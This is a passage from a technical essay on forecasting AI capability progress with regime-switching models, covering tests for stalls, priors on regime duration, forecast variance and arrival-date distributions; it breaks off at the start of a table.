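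Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014), in *Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters*, developed a test that requires fitting only the one-regime model. In the simplest case, the analyst subtracts average growth from each quarter's figure and checks whether positive and negative remainders come in runs, as they tend to when regimes persist. The test multiplies pairs of remainders, adds up the products with a weight of λᵏ for pairs k quarters apart, and takes the largest result over a range of values for the persistence λ.

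*Supplement to “Optimal Test for Markov Switching Parameters”* (2014) gives a 5% critical value of 2.45 if λ can range from −0.7 to 0.7, and 2.99 if it can range from −0.98 to 0.98. A rough calculation for the 14 ECI gains, using the large-sample formula, gives a statistic of about 2.1, which is not significant at the 5% level with either range. The wider range is the appropriate one because the filter example assumed a λ of 0.80, and the statistic is also below the 10% value for that range, 2.32. About half of the correlation between neighbouring quarters comes from the three zero gains in 2023.

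The test can also lack power when growth has ordinary carry-over from one quarter to the next, because a slowly fading shock and a persistent regime can leave similar patterns in the data. With a single carry-over term, the statistic breaks down where the size of that term equals λ.

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulate the test statistic's distribution instead of deriving it from theory. Their method generates, for example, 99 series from the fitted one-regime model, fits both models to each, and compares the resulting statistics with the statistic from the real data. If the real statistic exceeds 95 of the 99, the p-value is 5/100. A stricter version repeats this for other plausible one-regime parameters and keeps the largest p-value, which controls false positives even in short series. This makes the method the most suitable of these tests for AI data, though with 14 quarters it would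 often fail to detect regimes that exist. It would also count GPT-4's three zeros as separate evidence unless the simulated series carried scores forward in the same way.

Bayesian comparison compares the models' likelihoods, each averaged over a prior distribution for the model's parameters. Staying probabilities that don't affect the likelihood cause no difficulty, because they drop out of the average. But the result depends on the prior, even in a long series. Suppose the gap between the two regimes' means is between 0 and 5 points. Widening a uniform prior on the gap from 0–5 points to 0–20 cuts the two-regime model's average likelihood to about a quarter, because most of the wider range fits the data badly.

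In the ECI example, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common shortcut that penalises extra parameters, is about 66 for one regime and 68 for two. Lower is better, so one regime scores slightly better. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour cite evidence that the BIC can be unreliable in this setting, and a difference of two points would be weak evidence even if it were reliable.

### How much data US output needed

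Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour applied their package of tests to Hamilton's sample of about 130 quarters of US GNP, and none rejected a single regime when only mean growth could switch. With data up to 2010, their simulation tests rejected a single regime, but Hansen's test and the test by Carrasco and colleagues did not. With data up to 2024, the tests rejected it. If 130 quarters containing several recessions were not enough to reject a single regime, 14 quarters of ECI gains are very unlikely to be enough.

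Combining several series can make regimes easier to detect. Diebold and Rudebusch fitted a two-regime model to an index of income, industrial production, sales and employment from 1952 to 1993. Their test statistic was far above Garcia's 1% critical value, and the evidence was generally weaker in the four individual series. They attribute the weaker evidence to measurement error, which partly averages out in an index. A forecaster could similarly look for a common switch in the ECI, the time horizon and training compute, but the gain would be smaller because the ECI and the time horizon measure many of the same AI models.

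A test can reject a single regime because the volatility of growth changed, even if its average rate did not. When Carrasco and colleagues let both the mean and the noise switch in US data from 1952 to 2010, mean growth in the two regimes differed by only 0.10 percentage points a quarter, with a standard error of 0.23. The regimes mainly separated volatile periods from calm ones. Early ECI scores have the widest margins of error, so an analyst could similarly mistake a change in measurement quality for a change in the pace of progress.

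### Boldin's check on Hamilton's model

No single test is decisive, so Boldin judged the model by whether its estimates stayed stable and made economic sense. In his first check, he changed only the data and found the two better-fitting likelihood peaks described earlier.

The low-growth regimes at the other peaks had means of −1.57% and −2.09% per quarter, compared with −0.31% for the solution that matched ordinary recessions. They therefore captured only the sharpest falls in output, leaving milder recessions in the same regime as expansions.

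Boldin does not explain why extending the sample to 1986 removed Hamilton's solution, but his later results suggest a reason. Hamilton's expansion regime, with growth of about 1.1% a quarter, combined rapid recoveries of about 1.7% with ordinary growth of about 0.7%. Adding more quarters of ordinary growth would make the 1.1% average a worse description of expansions.

Boldin then tried simpler and more flexible two-regime models, but had to trade fit against plausibility. A model without carry-over terms, in which every regime had to last at least two quarters, gave plausible and stable estimates with no rival peak, but it fitted considerably worse. A more flexible model fitted better than any of his other two-regime models for 1952 to 1994 that had converged to sensible parameters, but its regimes had mean growth of 0.44% and 0.98% and were unrelated to recessions.

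His three-regime model of recession, rapid recovery and normal growth did better on both counts. Its log-likelihood was −200.7, compared with −210.3 for the best two-regime model of Hamilton's type over the same period. Across four overlapping samples, estimated quarterly growth ranged from −0.59% to −0.28% in recessions, from 1.66% to 1.83% in recoveries and from 0.58% to 0.85% in normal times.

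This is good evidence of stability, but Boldin says he searched for a specification that would produce plausible business cycles. He concludes that economists need reliable tests for the number of regimes before they take such models seriously.

We can run the same kind of check on the ECI by dropping the three flat quarters of 2023. With the assumed two-regime parameters unchanged, the log-likelihood of the remaining 11 gains is −21.7, compared with −21.0 for the best single regime. The two-regime example therefore fits the full series better only because of those three quarters.

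### Nine transitions and no exit

A forecaster may still want two regimes, because a stall is possible even if the data cannot confirm that one has happened. The forecaster must then set the probability of staying in each regime from one quarter to the next. Suppose that all ten quarters from Q2 2024 to Q3 2026 were fast. They contain nine transitions from fast to fast and no exit. If p is the probability of staying in the fast regime, the likelihood of nine stays is p⁹, which is highest at p = 1. Maximum likelihood therefore implies that the fast regime will never end.

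A prior distribution avoids this conclusion. The usual choice for a probability is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After s stays and e exits, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + e). So a and b act like counts of earlier stays and exits, and their sum measures the weight of the prior.

Under a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every staying probability is equally likely. After nine stays and no switches, the prior updates to Beta(10, 1), with a mean of 10/11, or 0.91, which corresponds to a duration of 11 quarters. The 5% lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/10, or 0.74, which corresponds to less than four quarters. A forecaster who expects regimes to last longer might use Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. The same data update it to Beta(28, 1), with a mean of 0.97, a duration of 29 quarters and a lower bound of 0.90, or about ten quarters.

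The chance that the fast regime ends within a year is 29% with the flat prior and 13% with Beta(19, 1). The observations are identical, so the whole difference comes from the prior. The durations are calculated from the mean staying probability. But averaging the duration itself over either distribution gives an infinite result, because both allow staying probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

Misclassifying one quarter can change the estimate as much as the choice of prior. The gain in Q3 2025 was only 2.0 points. If that quarter was a brief stall, the record contains seven stays and one exit, and the flat prior gives a mean stay probability of 0.80 and a duration of five quarters instead of 11. The filter example gives only a 2% probability of a stall in that quarter, partly because it assumes that fast periods seldom end.

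The slow regime's duration is even less certain. The four quarters up to Q1 2024 may not have been a stall, and if they were, they contain only three stays and one exit. With a flat prior, the 90% interval for the staying probability runs from about 0.34 to 0.92, which implies an expected duration of about 1.5 to 13 quarters.

Economists studying business cycles have enough data for the prior to matter much less. Kim and Nelson (1998), in *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, fitted a switching model to four monthly US series from 1960 to 1995. Their main priors implied average lengths of 10 months for recessions and 33.3 months for expansions. If those priors are beta distributions, they carry the weight of about 20 and 30 months of observations, compared with about 420 months of data. They then replaced both with a weak prior that implied an average duration of two months.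 The intervals for the probabilities of staying in a regime widened, but the estimated recession dates hardly changed. For AI, the Beta(19, 1) prior has the weight of 20 observations, compared with nine in the record.

### Where a prior could come from

History offers several base rates, but each describes something different from a switch in AI capability growth. To convert an average duration into a quarterly exit probability, we divide one by the number of quarters. If P is instead the chance of at least one event in n quarters, and the risk is constant, the quarterly probability is

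1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

| Evidence | Count or duration | Quarterly rate | Switch it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute before about 2010 | One exit in roughly 220 quarters | 0.5% | Slow to fast |
| Compute from 2010 to May 2024 | No known exit in 56 transitions | 1.7%, with a flat prior | Fast to slow |
| AI winters | Two in about 70 years | 0.7% | Normal to stalled |
| US expansions (Kim and Nelson's prior) | 33.3 months | 9% | Normal to stalled |
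| US recessions (Kim and Nelson's prior) | 10 months | 30% | Stalled to normal |
| Invented expert estimate | 30% over 20 years | 0.4% | Normal to disrupted |

The main advantage of the compute eras is that they come from AI itself. But researchers trained so few notable systems in the early decades that a slow or fast spell of two or three years could easily go unnoticed. The record is better suited to detecting changes that last a decade than stalls of a few quarters.

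Histories of AI usually count two AI winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when funding and interest fell sharply. These episodes resemble the stalled regime because disappointment with existing methods helped cause them. But they are defined by funding and expectations rather than measured capability, and the field was much smaller than today's industry. Winters began at a rate of 0.7% a quarter, far below the 4% chance of a stall in the illustrative four-state matrix. The matrix could be too pessimistic, or historians may name only the longest and deepest slowdowns.

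Past semiconductor shocks are the natural evidence for estimating the risk of disruption. The shortage that began in 2020 badly affected carmakers, yet Epoch AI's estimates of training compute fit one fast trend from 2010 to 2024, so a shortage in one part of the chip industry need not disrupt AI. If we count no AI-wide disruption in those 56 transitions, a flat prior gives an average risk of 1.7% a quarter and a 95% upper bound of about 5%. Both the matrix's 2% and a risk close to zero are consistent with this. The count is also of little use for estimating the effect of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because no such war occurred in the period.

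The best statistics on regime switches come from business cycles. Boldin estimates that a recession begins with a probability of about 10% a quarter, close to Kim and Nelson's prior of 9%. But recessions have different causes from slowdowns in AI progress, and regime durations vary even between economies. *Business Cycle Dynamics of Economic Growth in the OECD Countries* (Singh, 2016) found relatively short low-growth regimes in Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland and longer ones in Belgium, Spain and the United States. If rates do not transfer well between countries, they are unlikely to transfer well from national output to AI. Business-cycle rates are more useful for estimating how often a recession might reduce the money available for AI development.

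Forecasters can also ask experts directly. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published estimates of the chance that various events would derail progress towards advanced AI. Such estimates can cover wars or regulations that have no close precedent. But derailing progress means preventing a milestone from being reached by some date, which a six-month disruption might not do, so a derailment probability will tend to understate how often disruptions begin. Dividing a long-range probability evenly into quarterly ones also assumes that the risk is constant.

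The choice between these sources greatly affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster builds one prior from the AI-winter rate and another from the business-cycle rate, each weighted as 20 quarters of observations. After nine stays, the AI-winter prior gives a 2% chance that the fast regime ends within a year, and the business-cycle prior gives 22%. The nine stays favour the AI-winter prior by less than two to one, because stays were likely in most quarters under both priors. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in each would now put the chance at about 9%. Mixing the priors accounts for uncertainty about which source is right, which choosing one would ignore, but the result still depends on which sources are included.

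### When the chance of switching changes

All of these calculations treat the transition probabilities as constant. That is a poor assumption if the forecaster can observe conditions that make a switch more likely. Diebold and Rudebusch describe a version of the model, due to Diebold, Lee and Weinbach and to Filardo, in which a logistic function links each probability to observed variables:

probability of switching = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

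Here x is the observed variable, β₀ sets the risk when x is zero, and β₁ sets how strongly the risk responds to x. If β₁ is zero, the probability is constant. Filardo used an index of leading economic indicators for x. For AI, x could be the delay in deliveries of advanced chips, in months. With β₀ = −3.89, the chance of a disruption is 2% a quarter when deliveries are on time. If β₁ is 0.5, a three-month delay raises it to 8.4%.

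The filter works as before, with a new transition matrix each quarter. β₁ is hard to estimate because the AI record contains no industry-wide disruption, so the value of 0.5 is purely a judgement. A forecast several years ahead would also need a forecast of chip deliveries.

Constant transition probabilities are also wrong if regimes become more or less likely to end the longer they last. Kim and Nelson tested this by letting the chance of leaving a recession or an expansion depend on how many months it had already lasted. When they gave a 50% prior probability to duration having no effect, the data lowered that probability to between 3% and 7% for recessions, depending on the other priors. For expansions it ended between 28% and 67%, so the data did not settle the question.

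In Boldin's three-regime model, by contrast, the chance that a recession continued was 64% after two quarters and 71% after that, so older recessions were slightly less likely to end. But the standard errors were 17 and 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A chip shortage could plausibly show ageing, becoming more likely to end as new factories open. The four-state matrix gives a disruption a 40% chance of ending each quarter, so it lasts 2.5 quarters on average. If the chance instead started at 20% in the first quarter and rose by 20 points each quarter, reaching 100% in the fifth, the average length would still be 2.5 quarters. But only 4% of disruptions would last more than a year, compared with 13% under the constant probability. A disruption that had already lasted three quarters would continue for another 1.2 quarters on average instead of 2.5.

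An analyst can let the chance of a disruption ending depend on its age in an ordinary Markov model by treating each quarter of age as a separate state. The same filtering mathematics still applies, but the analyst has to choose five exit probabilities instead of one. A halt to training with an announced end date is an extreme case, because the chance of it ending is low until that date and high afterwards.

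The fast regime might also become more likely to end the longer it lasts, if the gains from reasoning models shrink as developers exhaust the easiest improvements. With nine stays and no exits, a forecaster cannot tell whether this is happening, and Kim and Nelson could not settle the equivalent question for US expansions with 35 years of monthly data. A constant exit probability is a reasonable default for the fast regime, but a forecaster who expects the gains to shrink should raise it in later years and say that the increase is an assumption.

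## How persistence changes the spread of the forecast

Two forecasters can agree on how fast AI progresses in each regime, and on the share of time it spends in each, but still give very different ranges for the next five years. Suppose one expects frequent, short stalls and the other rare, long ones. They expect the same average growth in the long run, but short stalls mostly average out over five years, while a single long one could last the whole period. Persistence, λ, measures this difference. It mainly affects forecast dispersion, measured here by the standard deviation of the forecast distribution.

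### The variance of total growth

Let Sₜ be 1 if quarter t is fast and 0 if it is a stall, and let d be the gap between the two growth rates. Growth in the quarter is then m₂ + dSₜ + εₜ, where m₂ is growth in a stall and εₜ is noise. Total growth over T quarters is

Tm₂ + d(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T) + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

The first term is a constant and adds no variance. The noise is independent from quarter to quarter, so its variances add up to Tσ².

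Neighbouring quarters tend to be in the same regime, so we need the covariances between quarters as well as the variance of each. If π is the long-run share of fast quarters, each Sₜ has variance π(1 − π). When one quarter is fast, the chance that the quarter k periods later is also fast exceeds π by (1 − π)λᵏ. The covariance between Sₜ and Sₜ₊ₖ is therefore π(1 − π)λᵏ.

*Moments of Markov Switching Models* (Timmermann, 1999) derives variances and autocovariances for a range of switching models. For the two-state model, it gives the autocovariance of growth between neighbouring quarters as d²π(1 − π)(p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1), which is the same result with k = 1. This autocovariance is zero when the next regime does not depend on the current one.

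The variance of the sum includes each quarter's own variance once and the covariance of each pair of quarters twice. There are T − k pairs of quarters that are k periods apart, so the regimes contribute d²π(1 − π) times

T + 2[(T − 1)λ + (T − 2)λ² + … + λᵀ⁻¹]

Summing this series and adding the noise gives the full formula:

variance = Tσ² + d²π(1 − π)[T(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) − 2λ(1 − λᵀ)/(1 − λ)²]

The factor d²π(1 − π) is the variance that regimes add to a single quarter's growth. It is largest when the growth rates are far apart and the two regimes are equally common. The expression in square brackets describes how this variance builds up over the horizon. Its first term multiplies the number of quarters by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is 1 when λ is 0, 9 when it is 0.8 and 39 when it is 0.95. The second term corrects for the ends of the forecast period, where quarters have fewer neighbours inside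 the horizon.

For two quarters, the bracketed expression simplifies to 2(1 + λ). For T quarters, it rises from T when λ is 0 to T² as λ approaches 1. The regimes' contribution to the standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of the horizon if there is no persistence, and in proportion to the horizon if the regime never changes.

### Twenty quarters from an unknown regime

In the filter example, growth is 4 ECI points a quarter in the fast regime and 0.5 in a stall, with noise of 1.5 points and a fast share of 0.75. With these values, average growth is 3.125 points a quarter, or 62.5 points over 20 quarters, whatever the value of λ.

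With λ at 0.8, the noise contributes 20 × 1.5² = 45 to the variance. The regimes add 3.5² × 0.75 × 0.25 = 2.30 to the variance of a single quarter, and the term in square brackets is 180 − 39.5 = 140.5. The total variance is 45 + 2.30 × 140.5, or about 368, so the standard deviation is 19.2 points.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. Its last two columns are for a forecaster who knows that the quarter just before the forecast was fast.

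| λ | Average fast regime, quarters | Average stall, quarters | Standard deviation, regime unknown | Mean, known fast start | Standard deviation, known fast start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 62.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 6.7 | 19.2 | 66.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 73.2 | 17.1 |
| Close to 1 | Far beyond the horizon | Far beyond the horizon | 31.0 | 80 | 6.7 |

When the starting regime is unknown, more persistence always widens the forecast. With λ at 0, almost every 20-quarter period mixes fast and stalled quarters. With λ close to 1, the whole period is either fast, with growth near 80 points, or stalled, with growth near 10.

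In that last case, the mean and standard deviation describe the forecast badly. The mean is 62.5 points, but growth has only about a 5% chance of falling between 55 and 70. A forecaster should report two scenarios with their probabilities instead of a central estimate and a margin of error.

Only the order of the quarterly growth figures contains information about persistence, so a histogram of them would not reveal any of these differences. In the simple model, Timmermann's formulas for the variance and skewness of a single quarter depend on the share of time in each regime but not on the order in which the regimes occur. All four rows of the table have the same single-quarter variance, 4.55, and the same skewness, about −0.41, which is negative because stalls are the rarer regime.

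Even the sequence of growth rates can make regimes look less persistent than they are, because noise weakens the correlation between neighbouring quarters. With λ at 0.8, that correlation is only 0.40. In one of Timmermann's examples, both staying probabilities are 0.99, which makes λ 0.98. The correlation is still about 0.2 when the gap between the regimes equals the standard deviation of the noise, and about 0.7 when the gap is three times as large.

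A forecaster who fitted an ordinary autoregression, in which growth depends on the previous quarter's growth, would underestimate the risk. An autoregression with the same one-quarter correlation as the regime-switching model, 0.40, gives a 20-quarter standard deviation of 14.3 points instead of 19.2. Its correlation falls to 0.16 after two quarters and 0.07 after three, whereas the regime-switching model's falls to 0.32 and 0.26, so slow periods accumulate larger losses in the regime-switching model.

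### Twenty quarters from a known regime

Knowing that progress is currently fast raises the expected gain. The probability of a fast quarter starts above its long-run share and falls back towards it, so the mean becomes

62.5 + d(1 − π)(λ + λ² + … + λ²⁰)

This rises from 62.5 points with no persistence to 80 when the fast regime is certain to continue.

The standard deviation rises with λ to a peak of about 18.6 points near λ = 0.89, where the fast regime lasts 36 quarters on average, and then falls. Below that value, stalls are more common but shorter, so their effects partly cancel out. Above it, a stall would reduce progress more but is less likely to begin. The chance of getting through all 20 quarters without a stall is 36% when λ is 0.8 and 78% when it is 0.95. As λ approaches 1, the standard deviation falls to 6.7, all of it due to noise.

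Persistence therefore widens the forecast when the regime is unknown, but narrows it when the forecaster knows the regime and expects it to outlast the horizon. The same split explains why identifying the current regime can be so valuable. The variance from an unknown start is the average variance within each starting regime plus the variance between their means:

variance = fV₁ + (1 − f)V₂ + f(1 − f)(M₁ − M₂)²

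Here f is the probability that progress is currently fast, and V and M are the variance and mean of the forecast starting from each regime. With λ at 0.95 and f at its long-run value of 0.75, the last term is 48% of the total, so knowing the current regime would remove almost half the variance on average. With λ at 0.8, knowing the regime would remove only 10%, because the starting regime matters for just the first few years.

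The forecast is much more uncertain if progress is known to start in a stall than if it is known to start in the fast regime. With λ at 0.95, the mean gain starting from a stall is 30.5 points, with a standard deviation of 25.0. The stall has a 47% chance of lasting through all 20 quarters, but it could also end almost immediately.

The formula also works with an intermediate probability from the Hamilton filter. In the filter example, the probability of the fast regime was 0.44 at the end of June 2024. With λ at 0.8, the forecast for the next 20 quarters would have had a mean of 58 points and a standard deviation of 20.3. That standard deviation is slightly higher than the 19.2 from the long-run shares, because the filter put more weight on the less predictable starting regime.

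By September 2026 the filtered probability was almost exactly 1, so the known-start column applied, with a mean of 66 points and a standard deviation of 17.4. The distribution is skewed towards low growth, so the usual range of two standard deviations either side of the mean, from 31 to 101 points, would be misleading. Even a path with no stalls has a mean of 80 points and a standard deviation of 6.7, which makes 101 very unlikely. A forecaster should instead take the range from percentiles of simulated paths.

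### When persistence itself is uncertain

The table applies when the forecaster knows λ. If 0.8 and 0.95 are instead equally likely and the current regime is unknown, both values of λ give the same mean. The combined variance is therefore the average of the two variances, and the standard deviation is 23.3 points.

When the starting regime is known to be fast, the two values of λ also give different means, 66.0 and 73.2. This difference adds to the spread, so averaging over the two values gives a standard deviation of 17.6 points, slightly more than either value gives alone.

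These comparisons hold the long-run fast share at 75%, but a forecaster who is unsure how long fast periods last is also unsure how common they are. After nine quarters without a switch, the two priors in the previous section gave average staying probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 for the fast regime. If the staying probability for a stall is 0.85, the long-run fast share is 63% using 0.91 and 83% using 0.97.

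| Probability of staying fast | Mean gain over 20 quarters | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 57.9 | 18.6 |
| 0.97 | 70.9 | 15.5 |
| Either, equally likely | 64.4 | 18.4 |

The disagreement over the mean accounts for about an eighth of the combined variance. Its share increases with the horizon because an error in the staying probability affects average growth in every later period, while noise and short stalls partly cancel out over time.

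### A check from productivity forecasts

Regimes in US productivity growth have lasted longer than the period most forecasts cover. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) divides trend growth since 1947 into a high-growth and a low-growth regime, which differ by about 1.5 percentage points a year. It finds high growth until the early 1970s, low growth for roughly 20 years, and high growth again from the second half of the 1990s.

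Quarterly productivity figures are so noisy that Kahn and Rich added data on labour compensation and consumption, which growth theory suggests should follow the same long-run trend. They also used hours worked to separate the trend from the business cycle. They estimated staying probabilities of 0.989 for high growth and 0.984 for low growth, which imply that the regimes last about 23 and 16 years on average and that λ is 0.973.

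We can put these estimates into the variance formula for a ten-year forecast, ignoring noise and the business cycle. If the current regime is unknown, uncertainty about regimes gives average annual growth a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 if regimes did not persist. Knowing that growth is currently high reduces the standard deviation by about a third, to about 0.4 points.

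Kahn and Rich's forecasts allow a rough check on the size of the effect. In mid-2002, the probability of high growth was 0.97 in their full model and about 0.5 in a version without compensation and consumption. With a gap of 1.5 points and their estimate of λ, this difference should change the year-ahead growth forecast by about 0.6 points. The actual forecasts were 2.75% and 2.16%, a difference of 0.59 points. The two versions also treated the business cycle differently, so the close match is partly luck.

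Better information about the regime hardly improved short-term accuracy. From the early 1970s to 2002, the full model's typical error for the next quarter was 2.97 percentage points at an annual rate, compared with 3.02 for the smaller version. At a one-year horizon, the errors were 2.99 and 3.00. Noise dominates over such short periods, so the accuracy of quarterly or annual forecasts would provide little evidence on whether a regime model is useful over longer horizons.

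The narrower forecast from a known regime also depends on identifying that regime correctly. With data up to the end of 1998, the full model gave a 69% probability that productivity growth was high. Later data raised the probability for that date to above 95%. The model produced several false alarms during the low-growth period. In 1986 it gave an 82% probability of high growth, which later data lowered to 8%. By the formula for the mean, a ten-year forecast based on the 82% figure would have overstated annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points.

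Even these tests were easier than real forecasting, because Kahn and Rich used revised data and parameters estimated from the whole sample. However, estimates from shorter samples going back five years gave similar results.

Even with more than fifty years of quarterly data, the duration of regimes was very uncertain. The estimated probability of staying in high growth had a standard error of 0.012. A probability one standard error below the estimate implies that high growth lasts about 11 years on average, while one standard error above the estimate exceeds 1, the value at which high growth would never end.

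Kahn and Rich concluded in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that trend productivity growth was still strong despite weak recent figures. Eo and Morley later dated the start of a productivity slowdown to before the 2007–09 recession. Assuming that regimes persist makes it reasonable to discount a few poor quarters, but it can also delay recognition of a real change.

### From growth to arrival dates

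Forecasters often want to know when AI will reach a given capability rather than how capable it will be on a given date. A gain of 40 ECI points, roughly the rise in the record from GPT-4 to the third quarter of 2026, takes ten fast quarters at 4 points a quarter. If progress is fast now and λ is 0.8, the chance of no stall in the next ten quarters is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

An average stall lasts 6.7 quarters. Progress continues during a stall at an eighth of the fast rate, so the stall delays arrival by seven-eighths of its length, or 5.8 quarters. Ignoring noise, the 40-point gain has a 60% chance of arriving in exactly ten quarters, and otherwise arrives later. Because ten quarters is both the earliest and the most likely arrival time, the distribution is strongly skewed to the right. The median is ten quarters, the mean is 12.9, and there is a 10% chance that arrival takes more than 19.

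Noise would widen the peak and make arrival in eight or nine quarters possible. Over ten quarters, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, or about 1.2 quarters of fast growth. That is much smaller than the delay from an average stall, so the distribution would still have a long right tail.

Dividing 40 points by the long-run average growth rate gives 12.8 quarters, very close to the mean arrival time. Most paths arrive sooner than this, 69% of them by the twelfth quarter, but a minority arrive much later and raise the mean.

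The next table compares different levels of persistence, with the same long-run fast share of 0.75, a known fast start and no noise.

| λ | Chance of no stall in ten quarters | Delay from an average stall, quarters | Median arrival, quarters | Mean arrival, quarters | Arrival with 90% probability, quarters | Chance of taking more than 30 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.2 | 13 | 13.3 | 16 | Almost zero |
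| 0.8 | 60% | 5.8 | 10 | 12.9 | 19 | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 23.3 | 10 | 12.1 | 15 | 4.3% |

Raising persistence from 0.8 to 0.95 brings the 90% date forward by four quarters but more than doubles the chance of a wait of over 30 quarters. The forecast becomes more concentrated near its earliest date but also gains a heavier extreme tail. A reader who sees only a single interval, such as the range containing 80% of outcomes, could therefore conclude that risk has fallen when very long delays have become more likely. It is better to report several percentiles for arrival dates, including one far into the tail.

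If progress is already stalled, even the central forecast changes. With λ at 0.8, the chance of gaining 40 points in ten quarters falls from 60% to 9%, and the mean arrival time rises to about 17.5 quarters.

Published AI forecasts are also skewed to the right, often far more strongly. In AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated coding, Eli Lifland's 10th percentile is five years before his median and his 90th percentile is 52.5 years after it. In the example with λ at 0.8, the 90th percentile is about two years after the median. The milestones differ, but stalls of under two years cannot plausibly produce a tail as long as Lifland's. A tail that long would require slow regimes that last for decades, or serious doubt about how much more progress AI needs to automate coding.

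### Stalls when progress speeds itself up

The analysis so far assumes constant growth within each regime. If better AI speeds up AI research, a stall also delays the later, faster stages of progress. The length of that delay depends on whether everything stops during the stall or computing capacity keeps growing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a model that can separate the two cases. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

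dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

Here K is installed compute and x is the share of it used for capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The function φ(F) is the feedback from capability to research speed, and in Gan's calibration it rises tenfold between the two milestones.

Gan reuses the illustrative scenario from his work on pause agreements, in which compute doubles every six months and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Research capacity, (xK)^ε, therefore doubles every year. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of the 18 months.

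Dividing both sides by φ(F) shows that reaching F = 1 requires a fixed total of research capacity over time, whatever form the feedback takes. If a stall stops everything, including the growth of compute, research resumes where it left off and the finish is delayed by the length of the stall. Gan calls this a stopped-clock pause and uses one to set part of his calibration.

If only research stops and compute keeps growing, developers resume with more capacity than they had before. For a halt that begins in month a and lasts L months, Gan's equations imply a finish in month T, where

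2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(a/12)(2^(L/12) − 1)

The table applies this to a complete halt of 20 months, the average length of a stall in the ECI example.

| Month in which the halt begins | Capability at that point | Delay if everything stops, months | Delay if compute keeps growing, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 20 | 16.1 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 20 | 18.0 |

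Growing compute halves the delay from a halt at the start but does little to reduce the delay from one near the end. After a halt at the start, developers still have nearly all the research to do, and they can do it with a larger stock of chips. By month 15, capability is only halfway along the scale, but most of the necessary research is complete, so there is less work left for the extra chips to speed up.

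Extra compute also reduces the delay from a partial slowdown. Gan calculates that halving the share of compute used for research delays the finish from 18 months to 22.1 months. If research capacity did not grow, the same cut would delay the finish to 25.5 months, because research would run at about 71% of its former speed throughout.

The extra compute shortens the tail of late arrival dates but cannot remove it. It can save at most the time that the remaining research would have taken without the halt, which is 18 months for a halt at the very start. Lengthening such a halt from 20 months to 40 raises the delay from 9.9 months to 24.9, and each further month of halt adds almost a full month of delay.

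Feedback makes capability on a fixed date much harder to predict than the arrival date. With the 5% quarterly chance of a stall used above, there is a 26% chance that one begins within the 18 months. Capability reaches 1 in month 18 if there is no stall, but is still at 0.10 then if a 20-month halt begins in month 6, whether or not compute keeps growing. In the model with constant growth, a stall prevents a rise of the same number of points whenever it happens. With feedback, a halt during the last few months prevents a much larger rise in capability than one of the same length at the start.

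The same mechanism shortens the response time in Gan's pause agreements. A follower six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.74 months if it did so in month 24.

The cause of the stall determines which case is more realistic. A war that stops chip production resembles the stopped-clock case, but a halt to training leaves chip factories running and new data centres opening. A stall that occurs because a method has stopped producing gains could fall in between. Developers might keep buying chips while they look for a better method, or poor results could lead investors to cut spending. Any extra chips would help only if the new method could use them well.

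In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, the feedback loop fizzles out and AI needs more compute to reach superintelligence. A chip shortage at that point would prolong the stall. A forecaster who combines random stalls with self-accelerating growth should therefore simulate compute separately, with its own probability of stalling.

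## Choosing between recurring regimes, one-off jumps and permanent breaks

A forecaster can read a sudden drop in AI progress in three ways. It may be a one-off jump, which changes the level of capability or compute but leaves the later growth rate unchanged. It may be a permanent break, after which growth never returns to its old rate. Or it may be the start of a new regime, in which growth differs for an uncertain time and then changes back. These readings can lead to very different forecasts.

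### One shock, three forecasts

In the regime model from the filter example, the ECI grows by 4 points a quarter in the fast regime and 0.5 in a stall, with noise of 1.5 points. The probability of staying in the same regime the next quarter is 0.95 for the fast regime and 0.85 for a stall. A stall begins in 3.75% of quarters, because 75% of quarters are fast and each has a 5% chance of leading to a stall. The average stall lasts 6.7 quarters and reduces growth by 3.5 points a quarter relative to the fast regime, or 23.3 points in total.

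We can build a jump model with the same average losses as the regime-switching model. Growth is 4 points a quarter with the same noise, but each quarter has a 3.75% chance of losing 23.3 points at once. Average growth is about 3.1 points a quarter in both models. For a break model, we can keep the 5% quarterly risk that fast growth ends but make the slow rate permanent.

Suppose the forecaster knows that a shock hit in the quarter just ended. The table shows the average gain, in ECI points, that each model then implies.

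| Model | Next quarter | Next 4 quarters | Next 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 3.1 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Regime | 1.0 | 6.3 | 52.1 |
| Permanent break | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

In the jump model, these gains are the same whether or not a jump has just happened. In the regime model, average growth next quarter is 1.0 points after a stalled quarter but 3.8 after a fast one, because regimes tend to continue.

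The models also differ in when their uncertainty builds up. The next table gives the standard deviation of total growth. The column for an unknown starting regime uses the variance formula from the discussion of persistence.

| Quarters ahead | Jump | Regime, start unknown | Regime, known fast start | Break, known fast start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
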